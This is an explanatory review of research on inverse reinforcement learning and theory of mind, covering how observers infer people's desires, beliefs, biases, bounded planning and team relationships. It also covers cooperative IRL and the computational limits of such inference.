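Sam and Maya both want coffee from the left café, and both have used the passage behind the office that makes the walk two steps shorter. Maya takes it every day, but Sam forgets about it on four days out of ten and goes by the street. Jara-Ettinger suggests that differences like this may be the greatest challenge in modelling theory of mind as IRL. The usual methods model everyone as choosing in the same way, so they predict that two people with the same beliefs and desires will behave alike. But people forget, misremember, get impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards, and their colleagues learn to expect this.

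To make sense of Sam, an observer needs a model of his decision procedure, meaning whatever turns his beliefs and desires into actions, including his errors and limits. The softmax rule has only one number for this, the consistency $\beta$. The street costs Sam 2 extra steps and he takes it 40% of the time, so

$$e^{2\beta} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.2$$

A step away from the café, anywhere on the street, also lowers Sam's total reward by 2. With $\beta = 0.2$, he should therefore turn away from the café at 40% of his steps and wander back and forth outside the office, but he walks straight to the café by either route. He plans well but forgets one thing, and no single value of $\beta$ can represent both.

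An observer also can't separate consistency from strength of desire using choices alone. If Sam picks one drink over another 73% of the time, the softmax rule implies only that $\beta$ times the difference in value is 1. He could have a strong preference and a low $\beta$, or a weaker preference and a higher $\beta$. The observer can fix the scale by setting the disutility of a step to 1, but then has to assume that Sam dislikes taking a step as much as Maya does.

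### Four explanations for the same noise

The softmax rule can fit a person's choices without explaining why she sometimes takes the worse option. Suppose the office kitchen has two coffees, and each day one of them is better by 1. Maya takes the better one 73% of the time, as the rule predicts for $\beta = 1$. Her other choices may be errors, she may have passing reasons that the observer can't see, or she may like variety. Rawat and Rust describe a fourth interpretation, which the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015. In this interpretation, Maya doesn't know which coffee is better until she checks, and she checks only roughly because checking takes effort.

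These interpretations have different implications for what would be good for Maya. The table shows the average value to her of three arrangements, where the worse coffee has a value of 0.

| Why she sometimes takes the worse coffee | She chooses for herself | A machine always fetches the better one | A machine picks at random, the better one 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes errors | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
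| She has passing reasons | 1.31 | 1 | 0.73 |
| She likes variety | 1.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Checking takes effort | 0.62 | 1 | 0.73 |

If Maya has passing reasons for her choices, they average out to zero over time, but she benefits by acting on them, so a free choice is worth $\ln(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$. If she likes variety, she gets 0.73 from the coffee and 0.58 from the variety, which also totals 1.31. If checking takes effort, that lowers her total by 0.11. A machine that always fetches the better coffee therefore helps her if she makes errors or finds checking tiresome, but makes her worse off if she has passing reasons or likes variety.

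Each interpretation has difficulties. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care how random their own policy is. The model with passing reasons usually assumes that Maya's reasons today are independent of her reasons yesterday, which fails if she has a cold all week. Matějka and McKay's result covers a single choice, and for a sequence of choices the observer would have to keep track of what Maya has learned so far. William Hoiles and colleagues nevertheless used costly attention in IRL in 2020 to model comments on YouTube, with a method that estimates both the rewards and the cost of information.

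The colleague could learn more by offering to swap Maya's cup for the better coffee. Maya should accept if she had made an error or hadn't checked properly, and refuse if she had a reason for her choice.

### Any desire can fit any behaviour

All four interpretations assume that Maya would rather have the better coffee, other things being equal. An observer who assumes nothing about her decision procedure can't conclude even that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the procedure as a function $p$, which they call a planner, that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, so watching her has nothing more to teach. The observer then looks for a pair that satisfies

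$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and returns $\pi$ regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs. For Maya, who walks to the café each afternoon, they are:

- a perfect maximiser, who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever Maya does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
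- an indifferent actor, who wants nothing and follows Maya's policy anyway;
- a perfect minimiser, who gets −1 for doing whatever Maya does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three predict her walks perfectly. A machine that accepted the first would try to keep Maya behaving exactly as she does, including her mistakes. One that accepted the second would have no reason to do anything for her, and one that accepted the third would try to stop her from reaching the café. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with Maya's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

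Observing a person in new environments can settle some of the ambiguities between beliefs and desires, but it doesn't help the observer learn how the person turns them into actions. On every street, someone who minimises the negative of Maya's reward will act the same as someone who maximises her reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do, won't rule out these contrived pairs either. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits Maya's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives her policy. A program that has the policy needs only a few more lines to construct any of the three contrived pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible pair also takes only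 a few lines, so "wants coffee and plans fairly well" is about as simple as "hates coffee and plans fairly well to avoid what she wants".

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify exactly where Maya goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would need to describe both effects correctly, whereas the indifferent actor has no errors to specify.

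This part of the argument is less secure, because the shortest program for Maya's policy might first compute what she wants and then how she plans. The contrived pairs would then contain the sensible one as an intermediate step. Even so, the observer would need a reason other than simplicity to identify that step with her desires.

### Do people share the missing assumptions?

People often agree when they attribute desires and mistakes to each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that a person's actions usually serve her desires at least moderately well. This would rule out the perfect minimiser, but it doesn't specify how well her actions serve her desires.

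The evidence suggests that people agree less about the details of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other answer. Asking someone directly may not help, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

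Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, provide a more direct test. They were concerned with people like a smoker who wishes she could quit. A model may predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what she values. Their algorithm allows for false beliefs and for temptation, which they represent by hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is $d$ steps away counts for

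$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. Unlike the usual discount factor, this rule makes people change their minds as they get closer to something.

Suppose Maya's office is five steps from a vegetarian café, where lunch is worth 16 to her. The route passes a doughnut shop after three steps, and another branch is two steps from the office in the other direction. A doughnut from either is worth 6. With $k = 1$, lunch is worth $16/6 \approx 2.7$ to her at the office and the nearer doughnut is worth $6/3 = 2$, so she sets out for lunch. When she reaches the doughnut shop on the route, a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch only $16/3 \approx 5.3$, so she has a doughnut.

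Evans and colleagues call an actor naive if she doesn't foresee giving in to the doughnut, and sophisticated if she does. If another route avoids the shop and is only one step longer, lunch by that route is worth $16/7 \approx 2.3$. This is still better than the nearer doughnut, so the sophisticated actor takes the longer route.

An observer who assumes ordinary discounting can explain the naive walk only as an error. If Maya had wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted lunch, she should have kept walking. With hyperbolic discounting and $k = 1$, both of her choices make sense if lunch is worth between 12 and 18 to her, so the observer can infer that she values lunch more than the doughnut she ate. But she might have been unaware of the nearer branch or preferred the other one, so the algorithm considers many combinations of beliefs, values, impatience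 and noise, and calculates how probable each is.

In the first experiment, 120 people watched an actor take a walk like one of these. They knew the actor was well informed, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. Like the algorithm, they favoured explanations involving false beliefs and simple preferences over those involving temptation.

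In the third experiment, 50 people saw an actor choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the actor preferred the vegetarian café, and 27 participants (54%) agreed. That is too close to half to establish what most people would think, but it suggests that people don't simply infer that someone prefers whatever they choose most often. It also counts against the idea that people's normative assumptions agree in detail, since nearly half the participants drew the opposite conclusion from the same three choices.

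A psychologist can include each observer's assumptions in a model of that observer, but an engineer who wants to help the actor has to decide which assumptions are right, and can't do that from the actor's behaviour. Evans and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They compare their algorithm with human judgements, but list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

### Learning how people decide

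An algorithm can allow for a bias such as temptation only if someone has thought of that bias first, and an algorithm that allows for the wrong bias can do worse than one that allows for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that looks for impatience may instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

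Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision procedure from data instead. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They first used tasks where they knew the reward, so that the network learned how the demonstrator plans. They then held the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's behaviour. In a second version, without known rewards, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They needed this assumption to rule out the perfect minimiser, so it acts as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

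Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have shortcuts for particular tasks. For example, Sam might forget the passage but never forget a meeting.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrators in a grid world. Some were naive or sophisticated about temptation, some were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Learning the procedure could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. This was partly a limitation of the networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms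 to improve as such networks did. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a machine would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about biases.

Research on simpler decisions supports combining psychological theory with machine learning. Ho and Griffiths describe studies in which people chose between two gambles with known prizes and probabilities. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models generally beat standard machine-learning methods. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unrestricted neural network predicted people's choices better than every existing theory, but a mixture of classic psychological theories did equally well with far less data.

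The colleague watching Maya on her street has a harder problem than the researchers who studied gambles. Each gamble listed its probabilities and prizes, so the researchers had a good idea of what participants believed and what they stood to gain. They also had choices from many people, while the colleague wants to understand one person from a few walks.

### Plans that stop too soon

An alternative to listing biases is to work out what a sensible person would do if they could think only so far ahead. Ho and Griffiths call the general idea resource rationality. People try to get what they want, but thinking takes time and effort, and their minds have limits. The theory could explain many biases at once, and unlike a list of known mistakes, it can be used to predict behavior in situations nobody has studied.

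Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built such a limit into inverse planning. Their actor searches for a route by imagining one situation after another. It tends to explore situations that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal. If $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching situation $s$ and $h(s, g)$ is a rough estimate of its distance from goal $g$, the probability of exploring $s$ next is

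$$P(s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how random the search is and is not a discount factor. The actor stops searching after exploring a random number of situations, its search budget. It then follows the partial plan it has found until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and plans again from there.

An actor's search can stop before the actor notices a problem. In one example, an actor wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, but it should have collected two other keys first and now can't reach the gem. A softmax planner sees every consequence of each action. If the gem is worth 10 and $\beta = 1$, it would waste the key only about once in 22,000 attempts, so an observer who assumes softmax must consider the goal very unlikely. Now suppose that a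 limited search would overlook the problem 30% of the time, and that an actor who wanted a red gem elsewhere would open this door 1% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the actor wants the blue gem rises to $0.30/0.31$, or about 97%.

Children seem to make similar inferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 18-month-old infants who see an adult's plan fail will offer to help.

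The observer's algorithm also saves computation by planning only as far ahead as the actor does. It keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the actor moves, the algorithm extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that match the actor's moves. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would first have to compute a complete policy for every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than a Bayesian IRL baseline, often with orders of magnitude less computation. This held for actors who backtracked or failed as well as for efficient ones.

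The budget in this model varies from one round of planning to the next, but every actor draws it from the same distribution. In a 2024 paper, Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas accounted for differences between actors by inferring a budget along with the goal. In one of their tests, on human chess games, the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill, a promising sign that the budget measures something about the person and not just how noisy the data are.

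A limited planning budget still explains only some of Sam's behaviour. It could explain why he overlooks the passage when he is in a hurry, but if he had forgotten the passage, he would overlook it even with an unlimited budget.

### When mistakes help the observer

An observer can sometimes learn more from a person who acts irrationally than from one who acts rationally. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a larger and a smaller prize lie near a hole. A rational actor keeps away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so an observer can't tell which one the actor would prefer. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the larger prize. An observer who knows that the actor is an optimist can infer this preference. An observer who mistakes the optimist for a rational actor may overestimate the prize's value or conclude that the actor doesn't mind falling in.

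Uncertainty can have a similar effect. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades off two kinds of mistake. Suppose Maya decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and getting soaked is three times as bad for her as carrying it on a dry day. She should take it when the chance of rain is above 25%. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, she would make the same choices as somebody who hates getting wet ten times as much. An observer can learn much more from her choices when the chance is 20% or 30%. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that they can make it possible to identify someone's exact preferences even if she doesn't decide optimally. But the observer still has to know what chance of rain Maya has in mind.

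### Getting to know one person

The colleague could learn Sam's decision procedure the way Shah and colleagues trained their network, by watching him in situations where she already knows what he wants. If he chooses between options that differ in value by 2, and his true $\beta$ is 1, 50 choices are enough to estimate $\beta$ with a standard error of about 0.2. This works only if the softmax rule describes his choices, and his walks to the café suggest that it doesn't.

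She can also test a specific explanation. Sam may take the street on 40% of days because he forgets the passage, or because he remembers it but prefers the street. Suppose she reminds him of the passage on five mornings, and he takes it every time. This is certain if he only ever took the street because he forgot, but has a probability of $0.6^5$, or about 0.08, if he sometimes prefers the street. The result favours forgetting by about 13 to 1, provided that Sam isn't taking the passage just to please her.

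Such tests also affect how a machine should help Sam. A reminder is useful if he forgets, but a nuisance if he likes the street. Yet in a 2026 survey of the field, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited. They also see a need to distinguish people who can't work out the best action from those who reason correctly from false beliefs. Studies of this question have tended to attribute bad choices to beliefs. Besides the research on tennis players, Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which participants in laboratory experiments chose badly because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule.

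Jara-Ettinger's proposal requires more than either diagnosis, because it says that people learn a model of how each person they know thinks and use it to interpret what that person does next. If Maya takes the street one afternoon, her colleague should wonder what has happened to the passage, but the colleague needn't wonder if Sam does the same.

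## What changes when the person observed is reasoning about other minds?

A restaurant near Maya's office serves a hotpot for two. It is worth 10 each to Maya and Sam if they both turn up, and nothing to anyone who turns up alone. A sandwich is worth 4, with or without company. On Thursday they are both free, and Maya buys a sandwich. She knows the restaurant is open and Sam is free. But she thinks Sam thinks she is away, so she gives him only a 30% chance of turning up, which makes the hotpot worth $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ to her.

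An observer who leaves Sam out will conclude that Maya prefers sandwiches. Allowing for false beliefs about the street doesn't help, because Maya has none and is instead wrong about what Sam believes about her.

As long as Sam's behaviour stays the same, the observer could treat him as part of the surroundings, so that going to the restaurant leads to a hotpot 30% of the time. But Sam goes where he expects Maya to go. If she texts him that she's in the office, the chance may rise to 90%, although nothing about the restaurant has changed. To predict that, the observer needs a model of how Sam plans and of how Maya thinks he plans.

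### Orders of reasoning

*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) ranks policies by how much reasoning about other minds they involve. An actor with a first-order policy ignores other people's goals, one with a second-order policy assumes that the others have first-order policies, and so on.

On Friday Maya owes Sam a report and wants to avoid him, while he is looking for her. Both usually go to the left café. Each plans on the assumption that the other is one order lower:

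| Order | Where Maya goes | Where Sam goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left |
| 2 | right | left |
| 3 | right | right |
| 4 | left | right |
| 5 | left | left |

If a colleague sees Maya go right, her order could be 2 or 3. If she goes left, it could be 1, 4 or 5. A colleague who hasn't heard about the report will treat Maya's going right as evidence about coffee.

Reasoning about other minds has no built-in stopping point. Yoshida and colleagues impose one by limiting the order of reasoning that each player can attribute to others. Within that limit, a player uses the other player's moves to infer their order, then plays one order higher.

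In one experiment, six people hunted in a maze alongside a computer player. A hunter could catch a rabbit alone for 10 points, or the two could corner a stag together for 20 points each. The computer used a first-order policy in some rounds, mostly going for rabbits, and a fifth-order policy in others, pursuing the stag. Models in which people inferred the computer's order explained their moves better than models in which people kept to one order throughout. The best-fitting limit on the order was 5.

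I wouldn't rely much on that number. It comes from the pooled choices of six people, and the computer never went above order 5, so the players had no reason to go beyond 6. Yoshida and colleagues note that economists' estimates, mostly from games played once, are nearer two steps, though those steps aren't quite the same measure. Ruiz-Serra and Harré point out that the model also assumes the players know each other's rewards. That leaves only their sophistication to infer, whereas IRL has to infer the rewards too.

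### Beliefs about beliefs

Maya's view of Sam may be much more detailed than an order, which is a single number, can describe. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) extends the POMDP to represent such views. In an interactive POMDP, the actor has a probability distribution over the physical state and everything relevant about the other actors, including their abilities, senses, preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may in turn be about the first actor. If there are no other actors, the model reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

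The number of possible beliefs multiplies quickly with depth. Take one fact, whether the restaurant is open, and allow only the probabilities 0, ½ and 1. Maya can then have 3 beliefs about it. If she also considers which of those 3 beliefs Sam has, there are $2 \times 3 = 6$ combinations to spread her probability over. She can put all of it on one combination or half on each of two, which gives

$$6 + \frac{6 \times 5}{2} = 21$$

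possible beliefs. If she considers which of 21 such beliefs Sam has, the same calculation gives 903, and one level further gives about 1.6 million. With probabilities in steps of one tenth, the first three numbers are 11, about 44 million and about $10^{73}$.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes the difficulty of modeling other minds as a curse of nested reasoning, which worsens two other problems: the size of the space of beliefs, and the number of policies, which grows exponentially with how far ahead the actor plans. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, keep a sample of beliefs at each level instead of all of them. This eases the problem of the belief space but not that of the number of policies. Their program also only has to plan, whereas an observer doing IRL would have to repeat the planning for every reward function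 under consideration.

### Recovering the rewards of a team

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, keep the problem manageable by restricting what one team member can think about another. The researcher writes down a few reward functions, called baseline profiles, that someone doing the task might have. Each member starts with a probability $b(m)$ for each profile $m$ of a teammate and updates it whenever the teammate does something:

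$$b'(m) \;\propto\; \Pr(a \mid m, \text{history})\; b(m)$$

For example, a call for help might have a probability of 0.3 under a sociable profile and 0.1 under each of two others. If all three profiles were equally likely at first, observing one call raises the probability of the sociable profile to 0.6.

The program applies this update to the recorded actions to estimate what each member believed about the others at every step. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL to one member at a time, simulating the teammates as that member would have expected them to act at each step. Many earlier methods assumed that teammates already knew each other's rewards and had reached an equilibrium, which poorly describes people who have just met.

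Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents, a Medic and an Explorer, who searched a grid for victims and had to work together to evacuate them. When the program assumed that each agent believed the other had the opposite of its real goals, the reward weights never settled, which makes sense because no reward can easily explain why a Medic would wait for a partner it expected to stay away. With more sensible profiles of the teammate's reward, the recovered rewards reproduced the behaviour fairly well, even when the teammate's true reward wasn't one of the profiles.

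The rewards themselves are less convincing. These are the Explorer's true weights and the ones the program recovered:

| What the program assumed about beliefs | Going to a teammate who calls | Searching | Evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| (true weights) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The Explorer knew the Medic's reward | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| It inferred the reward from a list that included the true one | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
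| It inferred the reward from a list without the true one | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

All three sets of recovered weights lead to similar behaviour with this Medic, but they describe an Explorer who mainly wants to evacuate victims, one who mainly wants to answer calls and one who mainly wants to search. These three Explorers might behave quite differently with a Medic who never called.

Like Choi and Kim's method, this one calculates beliefs instead of inferring them. If a real Explorer misread the Medic, the program would still assume that the Explorer had reached the conclusion given by Bayes' rule. Wu and colleagues used only simulated data because they needed to know the true rewards. They name human data as the next step.

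### Who is on whose side

Each of Wu and colleagues' agents pursues its own reward and adapts to the other. But people also act as teams, and an observer may know what everyone wants without knowing who is working with whom. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by modeling social relationships as combinations of two kinds of planning. In best-response planning, an actor treats the others' policies as fixed parts of the environment. In joint planning, the members of a team plan as if a single planner controlled them all and maximized their total reward. The two can be nested. For example, B and C can plan together against A while A plans against the pair. The observer starts with a probability for each possible structure of relationships and updates it with the softmax rule as the actors move.

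In their experiments, 37 people watched nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20, but at least two hunters had to catch it together and share the points. The participants rated whether each pair was cooperating and predicted the next moves. Both the participants and the algorithm could often identify the team after a single move. In one scene, a hunter followed another towards a stag and then turned back for a hare, and the participants and the algorithm immediately changed their judgments. The algorithm was generally more confident than the participants. It also matched their predictions of the next move better than a model with orders of reasoning but no joint planning, which can't represent someone who helps a partner at their own expense.

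Three hunters can divide into teams in 5 ways, but ten can do so in 115,975 ways. If each of the ten has five possible moves, there are almost 10 million combinations to consider at every step of a joint plan. Shum and colleagues accept that their method scales poorly. They suggest that people narrow the possibilities using cues such as clothing or language, which could also bias their judgments.

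### When the actor knows someone is watching

The observer is another mind that the actor can reason about. If Maya knows that a new colleague is trying to learn from her, she may choose her actions for what they will convey. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe this in a model that dates from 2016. The teacher imagines an observer who does ordinary Bayesian IRL, and favours paths that would lead this observer to the right reward function:

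$$P_{\text{show}}(\text{path} \mid R) \;\propto\; P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}$$

The higher $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the teacher chooses the most informative path. If two routes to a goal are equally short, a person who only wants to get there has no reason to prefer either, but a teacher will avoid the one that at first also leads towards another goal.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while the others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the more revealing route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. In the second experiment, 58 people crossed coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Those who were showing went out of their way to walk on safe colours and sometimes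 looped back and forth over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task.

These loops can mislead an observer who assumes ordinary goal pursuit. Say Maya wants to show her new colleague that a repaired footbridge on the way to the café is safe, so she takes a step back and a step forward on it, five times. With a step cost of 1 and $\beta = 1$, each pair of steps has a probability of $0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.105$ if she only wants coffee. If she likes the bridge so much that turning back is as good as going on, the probability is 0.25. After five pairs, the evidence favours a love of bridges by

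$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.105}\right)^{5} \approx 77 \text{ to } 1$$

Yet when Ho and colleagues ran a standard IRL algorithm on people's paths, it learned the rewards better from showing than from doing. One reason may be that the researchers let only the goal tile have a positive reward, so the algorithm couldn't infer that people looped over the safe tiles because those tiles were rewarding.

An observer who expects teaching can go wrong too. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker uses it half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees somebody take the pavement. If it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, it lowers the chance that the grass is allowed to one third. If it assumes the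 person is a teacher, it lowers the chance to zero, and it will be wrong if the person was an ordinary walker who happened to take the pavement when the grass was allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mistake is the worse one. Let $U(H, R)$ be how well a human and a robot do together, with subscript 0 for an ordinary person or a robot that expects one, and 1 for a teacher or a robot that expects one. Then

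$$U(H_1, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because the teacher has adapted her behaviour to $R_0$, and the second because $R_0$ is the best response to an ordinary person. In the data from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, the robot that expected teaching did no better than the other robot, even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suspect that this is because people differ in how much they teach, but estimating how much each person teaches didn't help. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught by demonstration played for the highest score.

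### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning and teaching as one problem. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the parameter $\theta$ that defines it. The robot therefore benefits from learning $\theta$, and the person benefits from teaching it to the robot.

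In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1, so somebody acting alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that $\theta = 0.5$ and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes. A well-designed robot should therefore expect people to depart from the behaviour that ordinary IRL assumes.

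The game avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs by making almost everything common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Both know the possible rewards and their prior probabilities, see the state of the world and observe each other's actions, so the person can work out exactly what the robot believes. Only the value of $\theta$ is hidden from the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving an ordinary POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and $\theta$.

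The assumptions made by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude most of what went wrong at lunch on Thursday. They assume that the person has no false beliefs about the world or the robot, and their best pair of policies requires the two to agree in advance on what each action will mean. They acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement, and leave open how two independent actors could reach one.

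The POMDP was also hard to solve, because each of its actions specifies what the person would do under every possible $\theta$. With 4 actions and 10 possible rewards, there are $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor and no longer required the person to be perfectly rational. Teaching still emerged in their solutions. They made the POMDP easier to solve, but didn't explain how a person and a robot come to share an understanding of what the person's actions mean.

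### What a faster computer would leave open

More computing power would help with nested beliefs, large teams and joint plans, but it wouldn't let the observer determine whether to explain Maya's behaviour by what she believes about Sam or by what she wants for him. Suppose Maya and Sam now have the hotpot together every day. Maya may care only about her own lunch and expect Sam to come, or she may go for his sake without considering what he expects. Yoshida and colleagues show that selfish players who reason deeply and altruistic players who don't can behave identically once a game has settled into equilibrium. Their behaviour can differ while they are still adjusting. If Sam starts to miss days, a selfish Maya should switch to sandwiches once his chance of coming falls below 40%, whereas an altruistic Maya who doesn't reason about him would keep going for the hotpot.

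The observer also has to decide whether Maya was thinking about Sam at all. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that research has concentrated on how to reason about other minds and neglected when it is worth doing. He cites simulations in which reasoning about what others think of you helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones. In his model, whether such reasoning is worthwhile depends on factors like how complex the situation is and whether the parties know different things, but the model is still a proposal for others to test. If he is right, an observer can't measure a person's order of reasoning once and assume it stays the same. Maya may think three steps ahead on the Friday when she owes Sam a report, then walk to the left café on Monday, after delivering it, without thinking about him.

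## Can the inference be run outside small worlds, and how would success be shown?

So far, Maya's colleague has only had to consider one street, a few cafés and one friend. A real town has thousands of places and facts that might matter, and the amount of calculation grows much faster than the town. Engineers have found ways to avoid most of this calculation, but some of these methods no longer infer beliefs or desires, and the usual tests can easily miss this.

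### One plan for every desire

To see how well each desire explains Maya's walk, an observer has to work out what somebody with that desire would do, which means solving a separate MDP for each one. A simple method is to guess the value of every state and improve all the guesses in repeated passes. Rawat and Rust report that each pass takes roughly $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions.

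For a street with ten positions and two actions, one pass takes 200 operations. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a pass may remove only 1% of the remaining error, so making the error a thousand times smaller can take about 690 passes, or 140,000 operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. If the state also records ten yes-or-no facts that can change while Maya walks, there are 10,240 states, and one solution takes about 145 billion operations. If there are four things she might want and each could have one of five values, the observer has $5^4 = 625$ reward functions to try, which takes about 90 trillion operations. A program can do much less work by skipping changes that never happen, but every additional fact still doubles the number of states.

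Uncertainty makes planning harder still. If Maya is unsure about all ten facts and treats them as independent, and the program considers probabilities in steps of one tenth, she could have any of $11^{10}$ (about 26 billion) beliefs at each position. One planning solution covers every belief she might start with, but the observer needs a new one for each desire and for each mistaken idea Maya might have about what her actions do.

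These figures are for particular methods, and a better method might need less computation. Complexity theorists study how hard a problem is for any method. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Some NP-hard problems, called fixed-parameter tractable, are still manageable when one particular quantity is small. Suppose that Maya may be combining any of $k$ errands in a town with $n$ places, and that the inference takes $2^k n^2$ steps. Doubling the number of places multiplies the number of steps by four, but going from 5 possible errands to 20 multiplies it by about 33,000.

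*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) applies this kind of analysis to inverse planning. Blokpoel had already stated the problem in the title of his 2010 master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. People usually recognise each other's goals within moments. If they do it by inverse planning, either everyday situations keep some important quantity small or people only approximate the answer.

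### What 110 million trips leave out

The IRL system for Google Maps learned from 110 million trips, so large amounts of data are not an obstacle in themselves. According to Rawat and Rust, it estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This is a much narrower task than explaining a person's behaviour. People enter their destination, so the system doesn't have to infer it, let alone infer why they are going there.

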